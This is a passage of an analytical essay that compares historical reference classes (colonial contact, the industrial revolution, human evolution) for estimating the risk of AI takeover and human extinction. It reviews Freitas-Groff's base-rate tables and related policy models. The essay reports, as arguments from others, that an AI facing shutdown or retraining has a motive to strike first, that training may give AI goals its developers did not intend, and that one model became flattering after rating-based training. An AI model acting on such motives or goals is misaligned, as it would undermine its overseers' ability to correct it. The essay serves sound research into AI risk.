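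Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who Was Colonized and When*, found that societies with a longer history of farming and statehood, and better technology in 1500, were less likely to be colonised and tended to be colonised later. In the 2012 version, these measures of early development accounted for about a quarter of the variation in who was colonised. Adding geography and disease raised this to over half, and distance from Europe was a large part of it. A smaller technological gap therefore protected people, which is some evidence against applying the average rate to every contact. Distance also protected them, but it would not protect people from software.

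### Trade, treaties and the Cherokee

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that trade and law could keep the peace between humans and AI. An AI that people can switch off or retrain whenever they like has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein suggest letting AI systems own property, make binding contracts and sue. Both sides would then expect to gain more from years of trade than from a fight. Hanson has similarly argued that we should care more about whether robots obey a shared law than whether they share our values.

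Some historical cases support this. The Portuguese paid China rent for Macau for almost three centuries, and both sides benefited. Tlaxcala used its record as an ally to win partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, a better outcome than most of its neighbours got.

But Portugal stopped paying China rent for Macau in 1849, a few years after Britain defeated China. The East India Company traded in Bengal for about a century with the permission of Bengal's rulers, then bribed one of their generals and took over. The Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States, are perhaps the most discouraging case. They farmed, traded with their neighbours, published a newspaper and adopted a written constitution. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. In 1838 the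 army drove them out anyway, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

Critics of the trade argument conclude that agreements protect the weaker side only while the stronger side would lose by breaking them. The usual answer is that AI systems would need property rights among themselves and wouldn't risk weakening those rights by robbing people. But colonists took native land while respecting one another's deeds, often to that same land. Agreements with AI systems may still be worth trying while people are the stronger side, since they would give the systems less reason to fight us now, though they can't guarantee that the systems will comply later.

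### How far the comparison fits AI

An AI carries no germs. It might make a dangerous virus or help someone make one, but that would take a deliberate act, whereas smallpox spread without anyone planning it. A forecaster therefore shouldn't apply the 90 percent population loss in the Americas to AI. Kokotajlo replies that disease helped the conquerors mainly by causing chaos, which other things can also cause, and that Albuquerque succeeded without any plague. But Albuquerque took ports and left the surrounding empires in place. Bengal would be a better example for Kokotajlo, because a private company gained control of a rich region of perhaps 30 million people there without an imported disease to help it.

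Both sides in these contacts were human, so the comparison understates the danger from AI in one respect and overstates it in another. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, who could have made up any gap in experience within a generation. An advanced AI might have a lead that people could never close. It might also have no need of their labour, which would make Tasmania a closer match than Mexico. On the other hand, developers have some influence over an AI's goals, whereas the Aztecs had none over Cortés's. Human conquerors did sometimes have scruples. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas campaigned for decades against the treatment of native people, and in 1542 the Spanish king banned their enslavement, though colonists often ignored the law.

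The biggest difference is that AI starts inside the society it might displace. Cortés brought his own weapons and depended on an enslaved woman, Malintzin, to interpret for him. Today's AI systems already know our languages and much of what we have written, so they wouldn't share his ignorance of the country. But they run on computers that people own, supply with electricity and can shut down. This gives people an advantage as long as they are willing to use it. Moctezuma had a similar advantage for several months, while a few hundred Spaniards lived in his capital and depended on his people for food.

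## The emergence of human intelligence

The fifth comparison is with the origin of human intelligence. Natural selection had shaped animals for over 500 million years before it produced one that could do science, and some people see this as the only earlier case of what AI companies are now attempting. Natural selection corresponds to the training process, and humans correspond to the AI. The comparison doesn't cover what humans did to other species, such as mammoths or gorillas.

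People draw two conclusions about AI from the emergence of human intelligence. The first is that AI's abilities might grow suddenly, as human abilities did. The second is about goals. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception, so training might not give an AI the goals its developers intended. Sudden improvement and unintended goals could each occur without the other, so each conclusion needs its own evidence.

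### Four times the brain of a chimpanzee

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson relied on his growth modes, the long periods of steady growth that began with farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought economic history was a poor guide, because everyone in it had the same kind of brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked instead at how the human brain had evolved.

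Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. Yudkowsky thinks the difference in ability comes mostly from better ways of processing information and less from size. Either way, a fairly small change to an ape's brain gave its descendants vastly more power.

He also argues that improvements didn't become much harder to find. By his figures, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to us. If each step had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second should have taken far longer than the first.

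Selection for intelligence may have grown much stronger in the later period, which could hide a slowdown. Yudkowsky answers with some standard population genetics. Suppose a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of surviving offspring by a fraction s. It has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6 percent chance and 875 generations. A 0.3 percent advantage would mean a 0.6 percent chance and 8,750 generations, or about 175,000 years. So if each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the last, brains would almost have stopped evolving. This is a good argument, but it only shows that cleverer individuals kept having more children. As Yudkowsky admits, sexual selection could reward a tiny mental advantage with many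 extra offspring, and an AI doing research would get no such bonus.

Natural selection improved the brain from outside, but an AI capable of recursive self-improvement would get better at finding further improvements with each gain. Yudkowsky therefore expects such an AI either to get stuck or to accelerate rapidly, with little in between. This part of his argument has no precedent in human evolution, since no ape or human has redesigned its own brain.

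Yudkowsky finds further support in our lack of rivals. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas only one species does science. But several kinds of human were alive until about 40,000 years ago, so today's gap exists partly because the others disappeared. Humans could also pull away from chimpanzees because useful genes didn't pass between them. Yudkowsky contrasts this with countries, which can copy one another's technology, and he attributes China's fast growth to such copying. AI companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so in this respect they are more like countries than species.

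### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano accepts that human abilities jumped and argues that they could because natural selection hadn't been working on them before.

A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing things, doing science or building on what earlier generations knew. Small changes to its brain might make it far better at all three, but selection didn't favour such changes until our ancestors' way of life made those abilities more useful. Natural selection can't favour a change because it will help distant descendants. It also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge even when the group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast,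 try to make every model more useful, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. That rise could still be fast. Christiano expected world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, whereas doubling currently takes over 20 years.

He also pointed out a limit on how much the human case can tell us. Suppose intelligence, like other technologies, improves smoothly when people work on it, and that there was then a 50 percent chance that natural selection would neglect it in the way Christiano describes, making a jump in human abilities certain. The chance of a jump was then at least 50 percent. If intelligence is instead jumpy by nature, the chance was at most 100 percent, so seeing the jump can at most double the odds in favour of that view. Someone who first gave it a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) should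 end at no more than 33 percent (1 to 2).

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said it rested on an argument from ignorance, that evolution was different and so AI might go differently. He thought we knew more than that. Natural selection turned an ape into a human by adding relatively few genes, and the result could master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which had played any part in its evolution. So at least one small change in design brings ability in a huge range of subjects at once, and AI developers might come across something like it. He added that having most of the technology often brings almost none of the results; chimpanzees, for example, don't drive cars with ten times a human's accident rate or get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

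Developers might also overlook simple improvements for a long time. Richard Ngo recalls in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Training produces most of a model's inner workings without anyone designing them, so people may not know what they are missing. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that people would keep pursuing every simple but powerful change. A reader replied in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* that such changes to apes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether people would fail to find the equivalents in AI.

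So far, the history of AI fits Christiano's account better. Language models that fell well short of people at most intellectual work already had hundreds of millions of users, and later ones took on more kinds of work. Developers didn't go through a long stage in which their models, like chimpanzees, were clever but useless. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that such models had a "weirdly shallow" generality, and a deeper kind might still arrive in a jump. But this argument becomes less convincing as the models do harder and longer tasks.

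### Culture

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and, as Klotz points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), took about 290,000 of those years to develop farming. The earliest members of our species already had brains about as large as ours, so something other than brain size must explain much of the later gain in power. The usual explanation is culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations.

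Culture could itself have appeared quite abruptly. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners includes 1/(1 − p) people on average, counting the one who gets it wrong. The average is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. So a slightly better memory, by making copying more accurate, could greatly increase how much a group remembers.

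Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks culture makes human evolution a "very bad reference class" for AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he argues that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the genes once. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human abilities jumped because people began passing on some of the learning that other animals lose.

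AI developers put most of their computing power for a new model into one large training run. They don't train millions of small models, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design, so they have no waste on that scale to eliminate. Pope thinks AI could still advance very fast if it took over AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expects either of these to be less abrupt than what happened to humans and easier to study beforehand.

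One possible reply is that AI still loses some of what it learns. An agent that works on a problem for a day may discover a lot, but much of it is lost at the end unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for training. If all the copies of a model could keep and share what they learned, the gain might be large. It would probably still be smaller than the gain humans made, because models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, while early humans started with very little.

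Culture also doesn't explain why chimpanzees, which live in groups and learn from one another, have never built up anything like our technology. Ngo gave a 45 percent chance that the main reason was a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, which would support Christiano. He gave 40 percent to the possibility that such skills aren't much use to an animal without other mental abilities, and 15 percent to their being too complex for an animal without those abilities to acquire. In either of the last two cases, an important ability becomes useful or reachable only once others are in place. That could happen in AI too, even if developers wanted the ability all along.

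### Contraception and the goals of AI

Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites for sex and sweet food because, in the conditions of the time, those appetites led to more surviving children. Later, people invented contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, and could satisfy the same appetites without the children or the calories. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay, Yudkowsky contrasted humans with imagined creatures who cared only about passing on their genes. Those creatures would eat because food helped them reproduce, and they wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control.

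Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly scores what the model does and adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve the score. This strengthens whatever produces good behaviour in training. An AI might behave well because it wants what its developers want, or because it wants something else that good behaviour brought in training. The difference might show only when the AI had new options, as it did for humans with contraception.

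An AI that understood what its developers had intended wouldn't necessarily adopt that goal. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who know what natural selection favoured would still rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm and egg donor clinics. People use the values they already have to decide how they would like to change, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do the same. However, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that human love and friendship depended on features of our evolution that gradient descent lacks, so they think an AI's goals would be strange and would go wrong in different ways from ours.

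Pope objects that contraception isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in new circumstances. A baby born today learns what to value from today's world, so in his terms hunter-gatherers and modern people are separate training runs. Natural selection shaped how people learn and only indirectly what they end up wanting, whereas AI developers train the finished model directly. Pope is right about this difference, and it makes the human case a weaker warning. But people inherit much of their appetite for sex and sugar, and these appetites now lead them away from what natural selection favoured, so the human case still has some value as a warning.

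*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests a closer comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose the trait they want, look at the results and adjust, none of which natural selection can do. Breeders can still get traits they didn't intend, as they did with bulldogs.

Jacob Cannell disputes that natural selection failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure people have done extremely well. Perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, and over 8 billion are alive now. But South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and people in more than half of all countries have too few children to replace themselves. People evidently increased their numbers for a very long time without caring about their genes, and many stopped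 when they had better options. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar change in AI, and a good record before such a change wouldn't rule it out.

We can also study AI systems directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005 but that direct evidence now far outweighs it. It compares this to estimating the casualties of a particular war, where almost any report from that war is more informative than the average of past wars. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the more optimistic character likewise objects to judging the whole problem by abstract reasoning alone.

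This is mostly right. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated one of its models after training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model became excessively flattering. The training had rewarded something a little different from what the developers wanted, as the evolutionary argument would lead us to expect, but they noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on some faults staying hidden until the AI is too capable to correct, and tests on weaker models can't show whether that will happen.

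### One case out of one

If we treat human evolution, in which abilities did jump, as a reference class with one member, Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent probability of a jump in the next case, and the Jeffreys prior gives 75 percent. They give the same figures for any class whose only member had the outcome.

These figures are very uncertain. Under Laplace's prior, after one occurrence in one case, the probability that the true rate is below r is r². The middle 95 percent of that distribution runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or from 16 to 99 percent. Under the Jeffreys prior, it runs from 15 to almost 100 percent. The standard method that uses no prior gives 2.5 to 100 percent, because even an outcome with a 2.5 percent chance sometimes happens the first time.

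The same figures apply to the argument about goals, since people turned out not to care much about what natural selection favoured. They aren't probabilities of extinction, mass death or loss of power. This class can't supply those, because natural selection isn't a group that can die or lose power.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they are valid only if the case was picked without knowing how it turned out. People discuss human evolution because it led to cities and spacecraft. Elephants, crows and octopuses also evolved considerable intelligence, and nothing similar followed. The rate is low if the class includes them, and 100 percent by definition if it includes only species that gained vast power. A case picked for its outcome will show that outcome whether the true rate is 1 percent or 99, so it is no evidence about the rate, and Laplace's estimate should stay at its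 starting value of 50 percent.

We can also study the evolution of human intelligence only because it happened. On planets where intelligence never evolved, there is nobody to record the failure. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a large group of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so very few people succeed. Those who do will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so nobody could tell from their times which locks were harder. In the same way, we may be unable to tell from our history how unlikely some early step was, such as the appearance of the first complex cells.

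Yudkowsky argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to humans was too short to contain a step of this kind, which makes the bias less serious for his argument. The bias also guarantees only that some intelligent species evolved, not that its abilities grew suddenly, because a species that improved slowly would eventually have wondered about its origins too.

Klotz also argues that an intelligent species will tend to judge success by technology and control over its surroundings, which are the things intelligence is good at. Judged by survival, horseshoe crabs have done far better than humans. They have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as we have, without developing any technology that could wipe them out. Klotz concludes that it is too early to say how the human experiment will turn out. Our power has clearly grown enormously, but we don't know how long such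 power tends to last.

### Fermi's uranium pile

Human evolution shows that a process with no foresight can produce general intelligence, and that selecting for a result can produce minds that don't value that result. One example is enough to establish that these things are possible, but not to estimate how often they happen.

One case can also be a good test of a theory that makes a definite prediction. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would need between 56 and 57 layers to sustain a reaction. With the 57th layer in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi ordered one more pull and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every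 two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. One trial was convincing because Fermi had predicted the result, and a mistaken theory would probably have predicted something else.

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope can each explain, after the fact, why human abilities jumped, so the jump does little to show which of them is right. They disagree about AI, where researchers can test whether small changes in design bring sudden gains across many subjects, and whether models pick up goals that their training didn't intend. Pope argues that if the mechanism behind the human jump is absent from AI, we should stop citing human evolution. If researchers do find that mechanism in AI, their experiments will be better evidence than human evolution is.

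## How far apart the resulting probabilities lie

We can't use human evolution to estimate how likely AI is to wipe people out or take power from them. Most of the other comparisons give at least a rough figure, but the figures differ widely. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* seems to be the fullest attempt to collect them. He puts the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how we interpret and combine the classes. He also estimates that AI would control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's resources.

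Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, gave the study a second prize of $37,500 in an essay contest with 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) says in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays. Freitas-Groff calls the study rough and non-academic, and asks people not to treat it as the last word.

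### From old records to fifty-year risks

Freitas-Groff looked for classes of events that the arrival of superhuman AI could plausibly belong to. In each class he measured how often something like extinction happened, how large a share of resources the newcomer took, or both. His classes include more capable species, earlier inventions, recalls of faulty products, accidents involving existing AI systems, the wealth of governments and companies, and known extinction threats such as asteroids. He has no separate class for the industrial revolution or for colonial contact. He considered counting minority languages that linguists expect to disappear, but decided this would mostly measure assimilation.

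The large mammals died out over tens of thousands of years, so he had to convert the extinction rate for the species class into a fifty-year risk. He gave weight to two assumptions. If AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, the fifty-year risk is close to zero. If the amount of thinking matters more than the time it takes, AI could get through a human prehistory's worth of computation much sooner. He estimated how much computation all human brains had done by the time of the extinctions, and gave AI about a 25 percent chance of matching it within ten years. He assumed that AI would match it within fifty years, so the full extinction rate applies under the second assumption.

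He then averaged the estimates. By default each one gets equal weight, but he reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another and raised it where a class seemed especially apt. Across classes, he gave the most weight to the more capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. These are his results for human extinction within fifty years:

| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
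|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | under 0.001% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI accidents so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes, weighted | – | – | 3.75% | 0.032% |

Equal weights for the five classes would lower the overall arithmetic mean from 3.75 to 2.6 percent, so his preference for the species class matters, but not hugely.

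Some of the estimates are hard to take seriously as evidence about extinction. The highest figure for product defects is the share of American car models recalled within fifty years, and the lowest is the chance of dying from recalled meat, about 1 in 5 billion. For AI accidents, he extrapolated to an accident that kills 8 billion people from a database in which at most a few dozen incidents involved deaths. None of the statistical distributions he tried passed a test of fit. He says these two classes are among the least informative, and he included them partly because other people might find them more useful than he does.

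The row for AI accidents also contains an error, since its average is larger than its maximum. His highest yearly estimate is about 0.01 percent, which comes to roughly 0.5 percent over fifty years. He probably copied the ten-year maximum of 0.10 percent into the fifty-year table by mistake.

### Shares of resources

His second set of figures is about control of resources within fifty years:

| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
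|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's projected share of the economy | 34% | 69% | 31% | 56% |
| Governments and companies | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Past major inventions | 1.3% | 18% | 14% | 9.2% |
| More capable species | under 0.001% | 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| All classes, weighted | – | – | 15.7% | 25.8% |

These rows measure different things. The species row uses quantities such as the share of the world's land that people use, which is about half. The row for governments and companies uses quantities such as the share of global wealth held as company assets and the share of people who are citizens of a state. The row for inventions instead gives the probability that a major invention transforms the world. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this difference but still averages the rows together.

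The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy must also be wrong, because it is below the lowest estimate it averages. The overall geometric mean of 25.8 percent looks wrong too. In Freitas-Groff's parallel table for the share that AI would eventually control, with no time limit, the overall geometric mean is only 3.3 percent. No class has a fifty-year figure higher than its eventual one, so with the same weights the fifty-year mean should be at most 3.3 percent. The 25.8 percent is the upper end of one of his headline results, that the mean for control of resources is around 16 to 26 percent. The 16 percent is an arithmetic mean and doesn't have this problem, but it does include the doubtful figure for AI's share of the economy.

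### Eight apes or 450 primates

The extinction figures for the species class range from zero to 67 percent, and much of this range comes from the choice of which newcomers to count. If humans are the only newcomer, the base rate is 50 percent, the share of large mammal species that died out.

The class can also include the harmless apes. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so Freitas-Groff divides the 50 percent by eight to get 6.25 percent for the average great ape. Dividing by the about 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11 percent. He does the same with genera, where the loss of 67 percent becomes 17 percent when divided by the four genera of great apes and 0.9 percent when divided by the 72 genera of primates.

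Dividing by eight follows the ordinary definition of a base rate, but the result, 6.25 percent, matches none of the eight species, since one removed half of the large mammals and seven removed none. Using the average amounts to giving AI a one in eight chance of being like humans and a seven in eight chance of being like gorillas or orangutans. One in eight seems much too low for advanced AI, and dividing by 450 seems absurd because it makes the class mostly monkeys and lemurs. But the undivided figure rests on one newcomer that we picked because it was so destructive. Freitas-Groff keeps all three versions and weights them.

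This also makes the species class look better supported than it is. Of its 17 extinction estimates, 14 come from four numbers about human impact, either used directly or divided by a count of apes or primates.

### Nine threats or eighty-one

No invention has caused human extinction, so an estimate from past inventions depends on how many of them could have. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of extinction or something close to it. He used the Jeffreys prior, which for no occurrences in n cases gives

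0.5 / (n + 1)

When he grouped the inventions into broad categories, the fifty-year estimate was 5 percent, which corresponds to nine categories. When he counted each invention separately, it was 0.61 percent, which corresponds to 81 inventions. Laplace's rule would give 9.1 and 1.2 percent. So the choice of prior changes the estimate about twofold, and the choice of how to count changes it about eightfold.

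Neither count is obviously correct. For example, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb could be one threat or two. Treating them as two assumes that surviving the first was no evidence about our chances of surviving the second. Grouping them avoids double counting but discards some evidence, because people could have survived one and not the other.

The record is also less reassuring than an estimate of 5 percent might suggest. Freitas-Groff asked how dangerous such inventions could be before our survival became really surprising. If each of nine categories had carried a 40 percent risk of extinction, people would have survived all nine with a probability of

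0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01

So nine harmless cases make only rates above about 40 percent very hard to believe, and 81 harmless cases do the same for rates above 5.5 percent. But Freitas-Groff thinks the 5 percent should be treated as an upper bound, because a prior that starts at even odds doesn't account for how long humanity has already lasted.

### Two ways to average

The overall figures of 3.75 percent and 0.032 percent come from the same estimates. The first is an arithmetic mean, in which Freitas-Groff multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. The second is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. With n estimates of equal weight, the combined odds are

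(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the last step turns these odds back into a probability.

Suppose two estimates are 10 percent and 1 in 10,000. Their arithmetic mean is 5 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.33 percent. If the lower estimate drops to 1 in a million, the arithmetic mean is still 5 percent, but the geometric mean falls to 0.033 percent. High estimates therefore dominate the arithmetic mean when the estimates are all fairly small, while one extremely low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean.

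A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing each zero with the next lowest estimate, a standard method called winsorising. But the result then depends on the next lowest estimate, and in the class of product defects the lowest is the figure for recalled meat. Adding a few more extremely safe products would lower the geometric mean again without adding any information about AI.

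Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, another prize-winning entry in the contest, warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The warning is fair for the 3.75 percent, most of which comes from the species class. But if exactly one class is right, and each weight is the chance that its class is right, the arithmetic mean is the probability of extinction. The geometric mean has no such meaning. People who regard the classes as rival accounts of what AI is should therefore prefer the higher figure, provided they believe the weights.

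### The five cases side by side

The following table is only an illustration. It compares the five cases on extinction, mass death and loss of power. Percentages based on only a handful of cases use the Jeffreys prior. A dash marks a cell that the historical records can't fill.

| Case | Extinction | Mass death | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools and general-purpose technologies | 2% (0 of 24) | – | – |
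| The industrial revolution | 17% (0 of 2) | 25% (0 of 1) | 25% (0 of 1) |
| The arrival of a more capable species | 50% (share of large mammal species) | – | – |
| Contact between technologically unequal societies | 17% (1 of 8) | 61% (5 of 8) | 83% (92 of 111) |
| The emergence of human intelligence | – | – | – |

The first row has two dashes because nobody has scored what each of the 24 general-purpose technologies did to every group it affected. Some groups clearly suffered mass death or lost power, including the people whom slave traders carried across the Atlantic. For the large mammals, we know roughly which species disappeared but not how fast their numbers fell each decade. Freitas-Groff cites an average fall of 69 percent in wildlife populations since 1970, but we can't work out from that average what share of species lost a tenth of their members within a decade. It is also unclear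 what control wild animals had to lose. The last row is empty because that case has no affected group.

The two entries of 17 percent show how little such numbers mean when there are few cases. The industrial revolution's figure comes from no extinctions in two cases, and contact's comes from one extinction in eight. Laplace's rule would give them 25 and 20 percent respectively, so the class with no extinctions would look more dangerous.

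The rows also refer to different groups. The extinction figure for technologies is about all of humanity, the one for contact is about particular peoples, and the figures for mass death and loss of power in the second row are about Britain alone. Counting Ireland as a second case would raise that row's figure for mass death from 25 to 50 percent, because of the famine of the 1840s. Most of the colonised countries used to calculate the 83 percent figure later regained their independence.

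*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how the risk from AI affects economic growth, says that history offers no precedents or even close analogies from which to infer the risk. That may be too strong, since each filled cell is about a real event. But no one should present the average of the extinction column as an estimate of the risk.

### Why loss of power gets the higher figures

Some of the gap between the probabilities of extinction and loss of power follows from the definitions. When newcomers wipe out a people, that people also loses control of its resources and future, so within any one set of cases loss of power must be at least as common as extinction. It can be more common, because a people that survives as a single community has avoided extinction but may have no power.

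A conqueror can take a country by defeating its army or capturing its government, but exterminating its people requires finding everyone, including those in places of no value. Conquerors also often wanted workers and taxpayers. An AI might lack that motive, so the gap between conquest and extermination might be smaller for AI than it was for empires.

Freitas-Groff found the size of the gap surprising. He attributes it partly to the fact that we have seen inventions transform the world but never seen one end humanity. He also notes that people and their organisations have captured a very large share of the world's resources, and that AI already looks set to do much of what people do.

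His numbers exaggerate the gap, though, because the two tables contain different classes. Only the first includes known extinction threats, which lower its average, and only the second includes governments and companies, which raise its average. He measured both outcomes in three classes. For species, the arithmetic means are nearly equal, at 6.7 percent for extinction and 6.0 percent for resources. For inventions, they are 3.9 and 14 percent. The difference is enormous only for existing AI systems, at 0.07 and 31 percent, but there he compares deaths in accidents with the share of work that machines could take over.

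AI could take over work while people keep control. A company that automates its accounts still owns the money, and people pay taxes to governments that they can vote out. Freitas-Groff allows for this when he says that what he calls takeover could in theory increase human potential. His 16 percent is therefore better read as a rough guess at how much of the future will depend on what AI systems do, not as the probability that people lose power.

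### What a government could do with the numbers

Freitas-Groff concludes that an existential risk in the single or low double digits, in percentage terms, is consistent with the historical classes. (Existential risk includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction.) To get an extinction risk well above that, a forecaster has to rely on the large mammals. He also concludes that the risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action because of a tiny probability of enormous stakes. Both conclusions seem right as descriptions of his classes. But the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 isn't a confidence interval, and the true risk may lie outside it.

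The difference could greatly affect public spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a country should spend on protection if it cares only about people alive today. He values a life at 10 million dollars, as American agencies commonly do. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year if AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, and zero if the chance is 0.1 percent.

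Freitas-Groff's average ten-year probability is 1.04 percent using the arithmetic mean and 0.007 percent using the geometric mean. Depending on which mean is used, a finance minister could conclude from the same historical estimates that the country should spend about a sixth of its income on AI safety or nothing at all.

Jones gives a simple approximate test for when to spend nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

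Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's main case, ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. W is proportional to the risk, so spending stops being worthwhile when the ten-year risk drops below about a third of 1 percent. If people also cared about one future generation, as Jones models it, the threshold would fall to about a ninth of 1 percent. To justify spending at a risk of 0.007 percent, the lives at stake would have to be worth nearly fifty times what he assumes.

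A minister who can't decide between the two averages shouldn't just pick the lower one. Giving each an even chance of being right makes the risk about 0.5 percent, and at that level Jones recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a related point about very small probabilities. The risk an expert calculates is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument is more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen, the small number can't be trusted. Suppose we are 95 percent sure that AI belongs with the known extinction threats, where the risk is 0.005 percent, and the alternative is a class where it is 4 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.2 percent, roughly forty times the risk for the known extinction threats, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that we chose the wrong class.

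Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation as a basis for policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Car insurers can tolerate estimates that vary by perhaps 20 percent depending on the data, but the top of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction is nearly 1,700 times the bottom. Their objection is a good argument against a law whose only justification is a particular percentage, such as a ban on releasing AI models that people can download and run themselves.

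It is weaker as an argument for waiting, because waiting is also a policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When officials can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough and disputed probabilities, or act as if they had.

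How much the spread matters also depends on the officials' options. Jones gets an answer of zero for small risks partly because he assumes that protection is very expensive. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk completely is worth about $700 per American, or roughly $240 billion nationwide, even at the lower ten-year average. A safety measure that cost $1 billion would pay for itself if it removed half a percent of that risk. For such a measure, knowing whether it works is more important to officials than knowing which average is right.

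## How the argument turns into reference class tennis

Freitas-Groff collected many reference classes and averaged them. In most arguments about AI, each person instead defends one class and rejects everyone else's. The argument can go on indefinitely, because nobody can tell from the statistics within a class whether it is the right one to use. This is called reference class tennis, a nickname that comes from a discussion that wasn't mainly about AI.

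### Climate scientists and a bear

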